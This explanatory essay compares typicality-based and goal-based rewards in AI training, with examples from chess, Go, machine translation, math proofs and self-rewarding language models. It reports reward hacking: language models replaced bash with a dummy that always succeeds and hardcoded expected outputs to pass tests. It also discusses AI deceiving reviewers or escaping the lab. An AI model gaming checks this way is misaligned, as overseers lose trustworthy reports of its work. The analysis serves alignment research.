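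Reward models also do far better on current benchmarks than a simple familiarity score could explain. For most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2, a model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score about 25%. The best model that Malik and colleagues tested scored 84.1%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with how well each model picked the best of 16 answers in other tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions.

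Most of the top models did worst at following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The model that scored 84.1% overall scored 66.3% here, and many other leading models scored below 50%. Instructions like this make the correct answer less natural than the incorrect ones, so a preference for familiar text would cause this kind of error. But the task is also hard because language models process text in tokens, without direct access to individual letters, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two explanations.

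RewardBench 2 also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct color above every incorrect answer, without large differences among the correct ones. This helps check for typicality bias, because a strong preference for "red" over "indigo" would lower the model's score though both are correct. The top model overall scored 81.2% on this part, and several others scored higher.

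### What corrections achieve

Some presentation biases respond to a fairly simple correction. Fein and colleagues take the average of a reward model's internal activations for long correct answers and subtract the average for short correct answers to the same questions. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents length. They then remove that direction from the activation h of any new answer before the model calculates its score:

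h_corrected = h − (p·h)p

They use the same procedure for hedging and for the position of the correct answer in a list. The procedure needs little labeled data and doesn't require retraining the reward model.

| What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the correlation between reward and length, among answers to the same general prompt | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy of the highest-scoring of 64 answers to math problems | 62.1% | 62.8% |
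| Correlation between the confidence one reward model favored and the correctness of its choices | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, with all corrections combined | 70.1% | 69.3% |

The corrections greatly reduced the biases they targeted, but overall accuracy barely changed. The confidence result comes from the model that improved the most. For two other models, the full correction made the correlation worse, and a half-strength version worked better.

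Removing one direction doesn't work for every bias. When Fein and colleagues tried it on the tendency to agree with users, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. They put sensitivity to a model's style in the same category, because style is mixed up with content and its effect on the score can vary by prompt.

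Clymer and colleagues had tried a related approach on the 15 hardest shifts in GENIES. They measured each method's gain in accuracy over the low-perplexity rule, as a share of what the network could achieve with direct training. The highest possible gain was about 48%. Standard fine-tuning gained 4%, and the best method, which scores answers along a direction in the network's activations, gained 12%. The best method did no better than chance, or only slightly better, on 6 of the 15 shifts.

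Other remedies leave the reward model as it is. Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges and giving less weight to any judge that finds a particular answer very predictable. Zhang and colleagues change the prompt given to the trained language model. They ask for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke, which increased the variety of the model's creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The model could evidently still give less typical answers after training, although the reward had made them less likely.

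## How does each kind of reward judge unusual behavior?

Making unusual answers less likely is harmful only if some of them are good. The table sorts the courier's possible mornings by whether the behavior is familiar and whether it succeeds. It compares an accurate goal reward with a typicality reward based on last year's driving record.

| | Example | Accurate goal reward | Typicality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
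| Familiar success | Bridge Road on an ordinary morning | High | High |
| Familiar failure | Bridge Road when the bridge is closed | Low | High |
| Unusual success | The passenger ferry | High | Low |
| Unusual failure | The wrong ferry | Low | Low |

The two rewards disagree only about familiar failures and unusual successes. A test without such cases can't distinguish the rewards, however large it is. For example, RED's low scores for collisions in the driving simulator fit either kind of reward, because every collision was both bad and unfamiliar.

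Comparing an unusual success with a familiar failure is the best way to tell the two rewards apart, because they rank the pair in opposite orders. GENIES included some pairs like this, but they are rare in ordinary data. If they made up only 10% of a test, and every other pair compared a familiar success with an unusual failure, a reward that measured only typicality would score 90%.

### Human moves and winning moves

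Chess offers many such cases, because researchers have trained some programs to predict what a person would play and others to win. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built Maia to predict people's moves. They adapted the network of AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, and trained it on games between people. Maia estimates how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each move. The logarithm of that estimate is a typicality reward, with those players' behavior as the reference policy.

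The table shows how often each program chose the move a person had played. The two tests used different positions, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

| Program | Aim | 2020 test | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, with limited search | Winning | 33–41% | – |
| Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero | Winning | Up to 46% | – |
| Maia | Human moves | Up to 53% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Human moves | – | 52.0% |
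| Allie | Human moves | – | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Human moves | – | 57.1% |

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a controlled comparison because it uses one network design for both aims. The network became Maia-3 when trained on online games between people, and raised Leela's strength by over 100 Elo points when trained on an engine's games against itself. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Versions of Leela with the new design beat Stockfish, the usual computer champion, in tournaments. The comparison isn't perfect, since Leela searches ahead and Maia-3 doesn't.

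The two aims often lead to the same move. In 63% of positions in the 2020 study, the strongest version of Leela picked the same move as the Maia trained on the best players. Stronger versions of Leela also matched people's moves more often than weaker ones.

A typicality reward can give a blunder a high score if the blunder is common. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Maia predicted people's moves better than Leela did at almost every level of move quality, including blunders. If most players of a certain strength would fall for a trap, an accurate predictor gives the losing move a high probability, so a typicality reward gives it a high score, while an engine that detects the trap gives it a low score.

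When Maia searched ahead the way engines do to win, it matched people's moves less often, by 5 to 10 percentage points. Allie's search, which was designed to predict people, raised its accuracy slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%. So searching ahead doesn't have to make a program play less like a person.

### How AlphaGo came to play move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Google reported that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Someone choosing at random among the roughly 300 empty points would have played it about 30 times as often. Fan Hui, a professional Go player, told Google Arts & Culture that the move went against all conventional teaching. A typicality reward gives the move a score of log 0.0001, or about −9.2. AlphaGo won the game, which is evidence that the move was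 good, though not that it was decisive.

The 1 in 10,000 estimate was an input to AlphaGo's own search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how an earlier version of the program combined such estimates with its estimates of winning. It simulated many continuations of the game, each time choosing the move with the highest value of

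Q(s,a) + 5 P(s,a) √N_total / (1 + N(s,a))

P is the probability that an expert would play the move, according to a network trained on about 30 million positions from human games. Q is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. N is the number of those simulations, and N_total is the total for all moves in that position. After the simulations, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

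Familiarity affects how soon the search tries a move, but its influence fades as results come in. Suppose the search has so far tried only one familiar move, with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.10 (a 55% chance of winning), and that untried moves start with Q = 0. A move with P = 0.01 would first be tried after about 66 simulations, and a move with P = 0.0001 after about 50,000. If the second move turned out to have a 60% chance of winning, the search would keep returning to it. After roughly 50,000 more simulations, it would be the most-tried move, and AlphaGo would play it.

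AlphaGo's strength depended on both parts. Playing directly from the human-move network, it rated 1,517 Elo. A version that searched for wins but used a cruder, pattern-based estimate of P reached 2,077, and the full single-machine system reached 2,890. Silver and colleagues also trained a network to win. It beat the human-move network in more than 80% of games but worked less well as the source of P, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas training to win concentrates on a single best one. *Matilda* (2026) similarly uses Maia-3 to guide a chess engine's search.

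Lee Sedol also made a move that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, move 78 of the fourth game, which he went on to win. A typicality reward learned from human play would therefore have penalized one of the best human moves of the match. A search that puts off improbable moves can miss them, which may be partly why AlphaGo lost that game.

### A proof that contradicted the experts

Mathematics has a strict standard for proofs, just as Go has exact rules for winning, and in October 2026 that standard supported a result that most specialists thought was false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n², and decades of work had improved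 on it only by logarithmic factors, so researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They assumed the same about the exponent of 3 for APSP, the problem of finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm behind both results. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. It instead found a faster way to solve that problem, without human input during the session.

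A typicality reward would probably have given this work a low score, because the conclusion contradicts an assumption made in many earlier papers. This is an inference, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams didn't test such a reward. An expert would also have had good reason to doubt the conclusion at first, since most claims to have overturned a well-tested assumption are wrong. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, applies the same rules however surprising a theorem is. It accepted the main results, including the earlier theorems they depend on.

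The inference is less certain if the reward scores individual steps, because it might have rated most of them as ordinary. The algorithm modifies one that Coppersmith published in 1982, using an identity that Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Most of the remaining work uses known reductions, which researchers had designed to show that problems were hard.

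Whether the result is a success also depends on the goal. It settles two theoretical questions, but the algorithm may be impractical because its fixed overhead is enormous. Even without that overhead, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would cut the running time by only about 1% on a million numbers.

### When the goal reward has a flaw

An accurate goal reward gives unusual failures low scores, but real rewards often have flaws that an agent can exploit. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hit the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes cites the boat as an example of an agent getting a high score in an undesired way. A typicality reward based on people's races would have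 given the circling a low score.

More capable agents find less obvious flaws. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained two language models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks with exploitable rewards. In one set of tasks, a solution passed a test if a command ended with the exit code 0. Many of the tests could not be overwritten, so the researchers expected no single trick to work on every task. GPT-OSS learned to replace bash, the program that runs the commands, with a dummy that always returned 0. In another exploit, a compression program written for one of the tasks saved the original data in a separate file and returned a short string, and the decompressor then read the file.

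A typicality reward based on ordinary programmers' work would score these tricks low, since programmers rarely replace bash to pass a test. It might not help as much against Kimi's most common exploit, writing the expected outputs directly into the code, because such lines look fairly ordinary. The reference behavior also has to come from before the training or from someone else, because if a model often cheats, cheating becomes typical for that model.

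### Why penalizing novelty blocks good ideas too

Move 37 and the fake bash both have a high estimated reward and a low probability under familiar behavior, so a system that uses only those two numbers can't tell them apart. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a penalty on unfamiliar plans could stop an AI from exploiting errors in a learned reward, but would also keep the AI from finding "novel ideas and out-of-the-box solutions".

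We can see the dilemma by adding a typicality term, α log π_ref, to an estimated goal reward. Suppose a new idea and an exploit both have an estimated reward of 10 and a probability of 1 in 10,000 under π_ref. The usual solution has a reward of 5 and a probability of 1 in 2.

| Plan | Score with α = 0.2 | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual solution | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| New idea | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Exploit | 8.2 | 0.8 |

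The new idea and the exploit both beat the usual solution when the weight is below about 0.59, and both lose to it when the weight is higher. Formal limits on how far an agent may depart from familiar behavior have the same trade-off.

The example makes the dilemma as sharp as possible by giving the idea and the exploit identical numbers. In practice, they may be unusual in different ways. A new algorithm is an unusual answer to a problem, while replacing bash is an unusual thing to do to a computer. One could penalize only the second kind by forbidding changes to anything that affects the tests. But that requires listing everything that affects the tests in advance, and Yudelson and Ivanov had not thought of bash, so their protections failed.

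### Ways to tell a new idea from an exploit

The most direct response to the dilemma is to check outcomes independently, so that the final score doesn't need a typicality term. This works best when a solution is much easier to check than to find. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* (2026) describes an AI-found counterexample to a conjecture, a list of polynomials that any mathematician can verify by hand. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the check. Running the tests on a separate machine with its own copy of bash would have defeated the dummy program, but it wouldn't have caught expected outputs written into the code. Catching those requires new tests that the model hasn't seen.

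Even a secure check covers only what it measures. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to make sure the statement means what it should. An essay or a business strategy may have no comparable check. Some plans also have to be judged before the agent carries them out. Byrnes notes that if an agent copies itself out of the lab or edits its own reward function, correcting the reward afterward is too late.

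Another option is to have a person review actions with low typicality before the agent takes them. The system has to flag exploits without flagging so many actions that the person lacks time to examine each one. The reviewer also has to recognize a good idea when it is unfamiliar, which even experts can fail to do. If Fan Hui was right that no experienced player would have chosen move 37, a professional asked to approve it might well have refused, though seeing AlphaGo's simulations might have changed that decision.

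Byrnes objects to relying on human judgment because an AI can learn to deceive the person. This is a serious problem if the agent earns reward for approval and writes the explanation the person relies on. It is less serious if the person can verify the result without trusting the agent, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams could. After Anthropic gave them the algorithm in September 2026, they worked to understand and simplify it before publishing in October, but few unusual plans will receive that much expert attention.

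A related proposal, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), rewards each step according to whether an overseer expects it to be useful later. The agent then gains nothing from a long-term scheme whose steps the overseer doesn't approve. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would limit what an AI can do. Move 37 illustrates this limit. To approve it without seeing how the game would continue, an overseer would have needed to understand the position better than most professionals did.

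## What happens when a typicality score is maximized?

An agent that maximizes a typicality reward settles on the single most probable behavior, so it doesn't behave like the people it learned from, who may almost never act that way. The agent can do better than those people if their less probable choices were mistakes, but the result may be useless if those choices carried information, as unpredictable words do in a text.

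### The likeliest run of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss. Its probability is 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^−23. Any given sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6^60 × 0.4^40, or about 5.9 × 10^−30, so all heads is about 11 million times as likely.

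Yet almost no real run is all heads. At a billion runs per second, it would take about 500,000 years, on average, to get 100 heads. Only one sequence has 100 heads, while about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences have exactly 60, and together these account for 8% of runs. About 99% of runs have between 48 and 72 heads.

The *typical set* is the mathematical name for the sequences that actually turn up. The *entropy* H of a distribution is the average surprise, or negative log probability, of its results. In the definition that Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, take from information theory, a sequence of N results belongs to the typical set if its average surprise is within a small margin ε of the entropy:

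H − ε ≤ −(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) ≤ H + ε

The typical set contains the runs whose average surprise per toss is within ε of the coin's entropy. When the number of tosses, N, is large enough, the set has a total probability of more than 1 − ε. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.673 nats per toss. For 100 tosses and ε = 0.05, the typical set contains exactly the runs with 48 to 72 heads. A run of 100 heads has an average surprise of only 0.511 nats, which is too low for it to be in the set.

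A typicality reward of the form log π_ref measures probability, not membership in the typical set, so something outside the set can get the highest score. A reward for having the right average surprise would avoid this, but it could still give a high score to a sequence that looks nothing like an ordinary sample. For example, a run of 60 heads followed by 40 tails has exactly the right average, but it clearly doesn't look like ordinary coin tosses.

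### With and without entropy

Let y be a complete run of behavior, such as a sequence of tosses or a whole text. An agent that only maximizes typicality chooses its policy π to maximize

E_π[log π_ref(y)] = Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The expected typicality score is a weighted average of the scores of individual outputs, and the agent chooses the weights. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so the agent does best by putting all the weight on the most likely output. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this argument for rewards in general. Unless several texts tie for the highest reward, a language model trained only to maximize reward should end up producing a single text, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

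Now suppose the agent also earns a bonus equal to the entropy of its own behavior. The total becomes

Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) − Σ π(y) log π(y) = −KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The agent therefore does best by imitating the reference policy exactly, including its rare choices. (Developers usually add a KL penalty to a goal reward, but here it is the whole objective.)

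If the entropy bonus has a weight λ instead of 1, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^(1/λ). The exponent has the same effect as the one that made a model keep telling the likeliest of three equally good jokes. For the coin, it gives these results:

| Weight on entropy, λ | Chance of heads on each toss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0 | 100% |

Text generation has a similar setting, the *temperature*, which usually applies to one token at a time. At a temperature of 1, a language model samples from its own probabilities. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely next token.

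With no entropy bonus, an agent that learned from the courier's ordinary mornings would take Bridge Road every day. The courier has only about a 0.6% chance of doing that for 100 mornings in a row, so the agent's behavior isn't typical, even though it avoids the courier's lapses of attention.

### Empty translations and repeated phrases

The first clear evidence of what goes wrong came from systems of 2018 and 2019, which are now obsolete. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a search algorithm guaranteed to find the translation with the highest probability under a model. They applied it to 2,169 sentences in an English-to-German translation task. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty.

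The usual method, *beam search*, keeps only a few promising partial translations at each step. It failed to find the likeliest translation for 57.7% of the sentences, but scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100. Exact search, which always finds the likeliest translation, scored 2.1. A stronger model still gave the highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8% of the sentences.

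Human translators almost never leave a sentence blank, so a perfect model of their work wouldn't rank an empty translation as the most likely. But a tiny error in the model is enough to cause this. If a billion translations of a long sentence were equally good, each could have a probability of at most one in a billion, and an empty translation with a probability of two in a billion would rank above them. This fits the finding that the most likely translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

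When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations as long as the human one, it scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, slightly better than beam search at 37.0. High probability was therefore a reasonable guide to quality among translations of the right length. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) describes another remedy, choosing a translation from a cluster of similar, probable candidates. This excludes the empty sentence, which resembles none of the other candidates.

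Maximizing probability led to repetition in open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter language model, continue the openings of 5,000 web pages. They measured each continuation's perplexity and checked whether it ended in a loop.

| Text | Perplexity | Stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
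| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Likeliest next token every time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that make up 95% of the probability | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Each time GPT-2 repeated a phrase, another repetition became more probable. Holtzman and colleagues argue that people don't write the most predictable text because they avoid stating the obvious. If every word were easy to predict, the text would tell the reader very little.

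Sampling from all tokens should have imitated human writing perfectly, but it produced incoherent text that was less predictable than what people write. This happened because the model gave too much total probability to thousands of unlikely tokens. Excluding those tokens and sampling from the rest worked best. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the training objective for much of the repetition. They trained models to make repeated text less probable, and beam search then produced better writing. Maximization made the text dull partly by magnifying errors in the model's probabilities.

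Image models gave high scores to pictures they would never have produced. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model needed 3.464 bits per dimension to encode new photographs of animals and vehicles but only 2.389 for house numbers, which means it assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood. The 2019 paper suggests that house numbers, like 100 heads, score high but lie outside the typical set. It also notes that another group had considered this explanation and decided it wasn't a crucial factor.

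A likelihood score can also reward an agent for doing nothing. Escontrela and colleagues found that VIPER's video model gave high scores to robot arms that stayed still, so the trained arms rarely moved. The arms moved more once the researchers trained the video model on every fourth frame instead of every frame.

### Models that reward their own confidence

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models on typicality rewards that the models compute from their own outputs. A *confidence reward* scores an answer by the probability the model assigns to it or by the model's certainty about it. For a *majority-vote reward*, the model answers a question many times, and each attempt that matches the most common answer gets one point. Nobody has to supply correct answers for either reward. The reference policy is the model itself, so it changes as the model learns.

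With a full entropy bonus, a model that scored answers by their log probability would have nothing to learn, because it already imitates itself perfectly. Any change has to come from making already common answers more common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast this happens with majority votes in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. If training reached the optimum in each round, with a KL penalty of weight β for moving away from the previous round's model, each round would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β).

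If a model gives its most common answer 40% of the time and β is 1, that answer's share would rise to 64%, 83%, 93% and 97% over four rounds. Real training makes only part of this change each round, but He and colleagues prove that it reaches the same limit if the majority answer never changes and its share keeps growing. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar result and notes that it holds whether the answer is right or wrong.

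Maximizing a typicality score can help a great deal at first, since the right answer may be a model's most common one even when most of its attempts are wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the most common of its 32 answers to each math problem. The model's average accuracy on three other math tests peaked at about double its level before training. On two of the three training sets, the peak essentially matched that of a model trained on the correct answers.

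On the third set, which had 17,398 problems, the model reached 75% of the final performance of a model trained on correct answers. Its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, it wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This earned the highest possible reward because all 32 attempts agreed. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but choosing when to stop required a small set of problems with known answers.

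He et al. compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found the same rise and fall with all of them. The failures resembled those of 2019. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, answers became very short, as in translation. When the reward averaged certainty over the tokens, the model padded its answers with repetition. Majority voting lasted longer, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

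Sometimes a model works out the right answer but gives a different one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculating that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then giving 0 as its final answer. The model also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. Answering 0 every time is an easy way to make all attempts agree.

Training on fewer problems can delay the collapse, although more data usually helps. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing how it handles others.

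The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, but in a related model already trained on worked reasoning, the reward matched the correct answers more than 80% of the time throughout training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) kept training stable by also using the model's answers to rephrased questions, presumably because answers are less likely to match by accident when the wording changes.

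*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether training on wrong majority answers caused the model's performance to collapse. Excluding those answers stabilized performance. When they were included, the majority answers became less accurate before the collapse, so each round of training passed more errors on to the next.

### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

Training on wrong answers can still improve a model, which is surprising if wrong answers cause the collapse. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, it improved on other tests.

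*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training update combines changes from many problems. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if other wrong votes push the model in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, while the effects of the correct votes add up.

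They tested this by giving wrong labels to some answers and comparing the resulting update with the one from correct labels. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they point in opposing directions.

| Labels | Share wrong | Agreement with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Errors at random | 20% | 1.01 |
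| Errors that favor short answers | 20% | 0.29 |
| Errors that favor short answers | 31% | −0.13 |

(The estimate for random errors can exceed 1 by chance.) Errors that followed a common rule were ruinous, even though the same share of random errors was harmless. Answering 0 to every question is also an error shared by all the problems, which may be why training doesn't recover once that answer spreads. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail for widespread misconceptions too.

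Even while training is stable, the model learns more from correct labels than from majority votes. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single answer on 500 math problems rose by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with correct labels. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with correct labels. Training on votes mostly made the model give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by majority vote over 64.

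This limit isn't absolute. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on votes raised a model's majority accuracy from 66.4% to 85.2%. In their own run, the majority answer was wrong on 66 hard problems and later became correct on 13 of them, though the model hadn't trained on those problems, so what it learned from other problems must have helped. Their runs were short and used a single model, so they don't show how long the errors keep canceling.

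### When common choices beat every demonstrator

Errors can also cancel across people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players under a rating cap. At a temperature near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, although nothing in their training rewarded winning.

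A model that copies a group of players exactly, each equally often, gets their average result, so plain imitation can't do better than the best player. Lowering the temperature turns the imitation into a vote, and the model plays the most common move. The table shows two invented positions.

| What the players do | Imitation finds the best move | Always playing the most common move finds it |
|---|---|---|
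| 60% find the best move; four different mistakes get 10% each | 60% of the time | Always |
| 40% find the best move; 60% fall into the same trap | 40% of the time | Never |

The best move wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other move, even without a majority. The vote can also combine players' different strengths. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each expert is perfect in some positions and plays at random in the rest, the vote beats all of them, provided the test includes positions from more than one expert's specialty. In the games, the gain came largely from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

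A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think these players' choices were too similar for a vote to correct their mistakes, and they did find that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. But the other two models also peaked at about 1500, so the limit may instead come from the network, which is small and is given only a list of moves, not the board.

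A vote also can't produce a move that nobody makes, so it would not have produced AlphaGo's move 37. Zhang and colleagues say their result shows the removal of errors, not the discovery of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

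## When is it safe to optimize a learned goal?

To find good solutions that no demonstrator would try, an agent needs a reward that scores how well it achieves the goal, not how closely it follows the familiar method. Maximizing such a reward is safe only if the reward accurately scores the behavior that results. Accuracy on the training data doesn't guarantee this, because maximization favors behavior that the reward scores too highly, however rare that behavior was in the data.

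### A tiny average error

Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1 and an ordinary delivery is worth 0.9. Once in 10,000 deliveries, the courier scans a parcel as delivered but leaves it in the van. The true reward for this is 0, but the reward model gives it 1. If the model scores everything else correctly, its average error is only 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 random deliveries would miss the flaw about 90% of the time. But an agent that maximizes the model's score will leave every parcel in the van. The model's average error on the agent's behavior is then 1, and each parcel earns 0.9 less true reward than an ordinary delivery would.

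How much the agent loses depends on whether the model overestimates or underestimates an action's reward. If the model gave 0 to a rare action worth 1, the agent would avoid that action and make ordinary deliveries instead, losing only 0.1.

Even a simple optimizer can find the flaw. *Best-of-N sampling* draws N attempts from a reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so it selects the attempt with the undelivered parcel whenever that attempt is drawn. The chance of drawing it is 1% for N = 100, 10% for N = 1,000 and 63% for N = 10,000.

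*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data include every action in every state with some positive probability. But it also proves that, for any fixed average error above zero, there are data distributions for which a reward model can have an error that low and still lead to a policy with high regret. This happens when the data almost never contain the behavior of some bad policy.

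The average error may have to be very low for optimization to be safe. If the rarest action makes up a share d of the data and the average error is e, the error on that action can be as large as e/d. To guarantee an error below 0.01 on a one-in-10,000 action, the average error has to be below 0.000001.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express the same problem with a coverage number for a policy π:

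C = E_π[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, its average error on π's answers is at most √(C ε²). For an agent that always takes an action the reference policy takes once in 10,000 times, C is 10,000. In the parcel example, the mean squared error is 0.0001, so the bound is 1, which equals the reward model's error on the agent's action.

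Huang and colleagues also prove that any method of choosing answers that relies on a base model and an imperfect reward model will, in some cases, fall short of a policy with coverage number C by at least a quarter of √(C ε²). Their upper bound on the regret of best-of-N sampling has one term that shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer, and another that grows as √(N ε²), because it is also more likely to include an overrated one. In a test on grade-school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased.

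### When a step toward the goal becomes the goal

The undelivered parcel was an isolated error, but rewarding a useful step as if it were valuable in itself causes a more systematic one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state environment to show that even a small amount of this error can cause misalignment. In the *common* state, the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to move on succeeds only with a small probability q. If it succeeds, it enters the *instrumental* state, where it loses one point per step. From there it can stay or move to the *terminal* state, which gives a large reward M and leads back to the common state.

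Suppose M is 100 and q is 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 points per round, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 points in the instrumental state, a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal.

| | Always moving on | Staying in the instrumental state |
|---|---|---|
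| True reward per step | 0.97 | −1 |
| Learned reward per step | 1.03 | 5 |

An agent that maximizes the learned reward stays forever in the instrumental state, one step short of the goal. No policy does worse under the true reward. A smaller mistake would have the same effect, since staying earns more learned reward than going on to the goal whenever the instrumental state gives more than qM/(1+q), here 0.99 points. The mistake would be hard to detect from a good agent's demonstrations, because such an agent spends only one step in 102 in that state.

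The general theorem covers learned rewards that mix the true reward r with the long-run value V of each state:

r̂(s) = (1 − w) r(s) + w V(s)

However small the weight w, maximizing r̂ leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and q small enough. With M = 100 and q = 0.01, a weight of just over 2% is enough. The instrumental state is one step from the goal, so its value is almost as high as the goal's.

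People's choices can produce this mixture because someone comparing two short clips may consider what is likely to happen next as well as what the clips show. Marklund and colleagues analyze a learner that assumes people count only the rewards within each clip. If the learner has unlimited comparisons of single moves that link all the states, it learns V plus a constant and treats that as the reward.

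Using the value function V as a reward is worse than using the exact advantage, which Knox and colleagues found harmless in an unchanging environment. Neither the advantage nor potential shaping rewards an agent for lingering, but a reward equal to V does so at every step.

The problem is severe in environments where the agent can visit the most rewarding states only rarely and can stay in some promising state whose true reward is well below average. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has both features. In a 2018 experiment that Marklund and colleagues discuss, an agent that had to use a ladder on the way to a key climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game, while the agent could keep collecting the learned reward for being on the ladder indefinitely.

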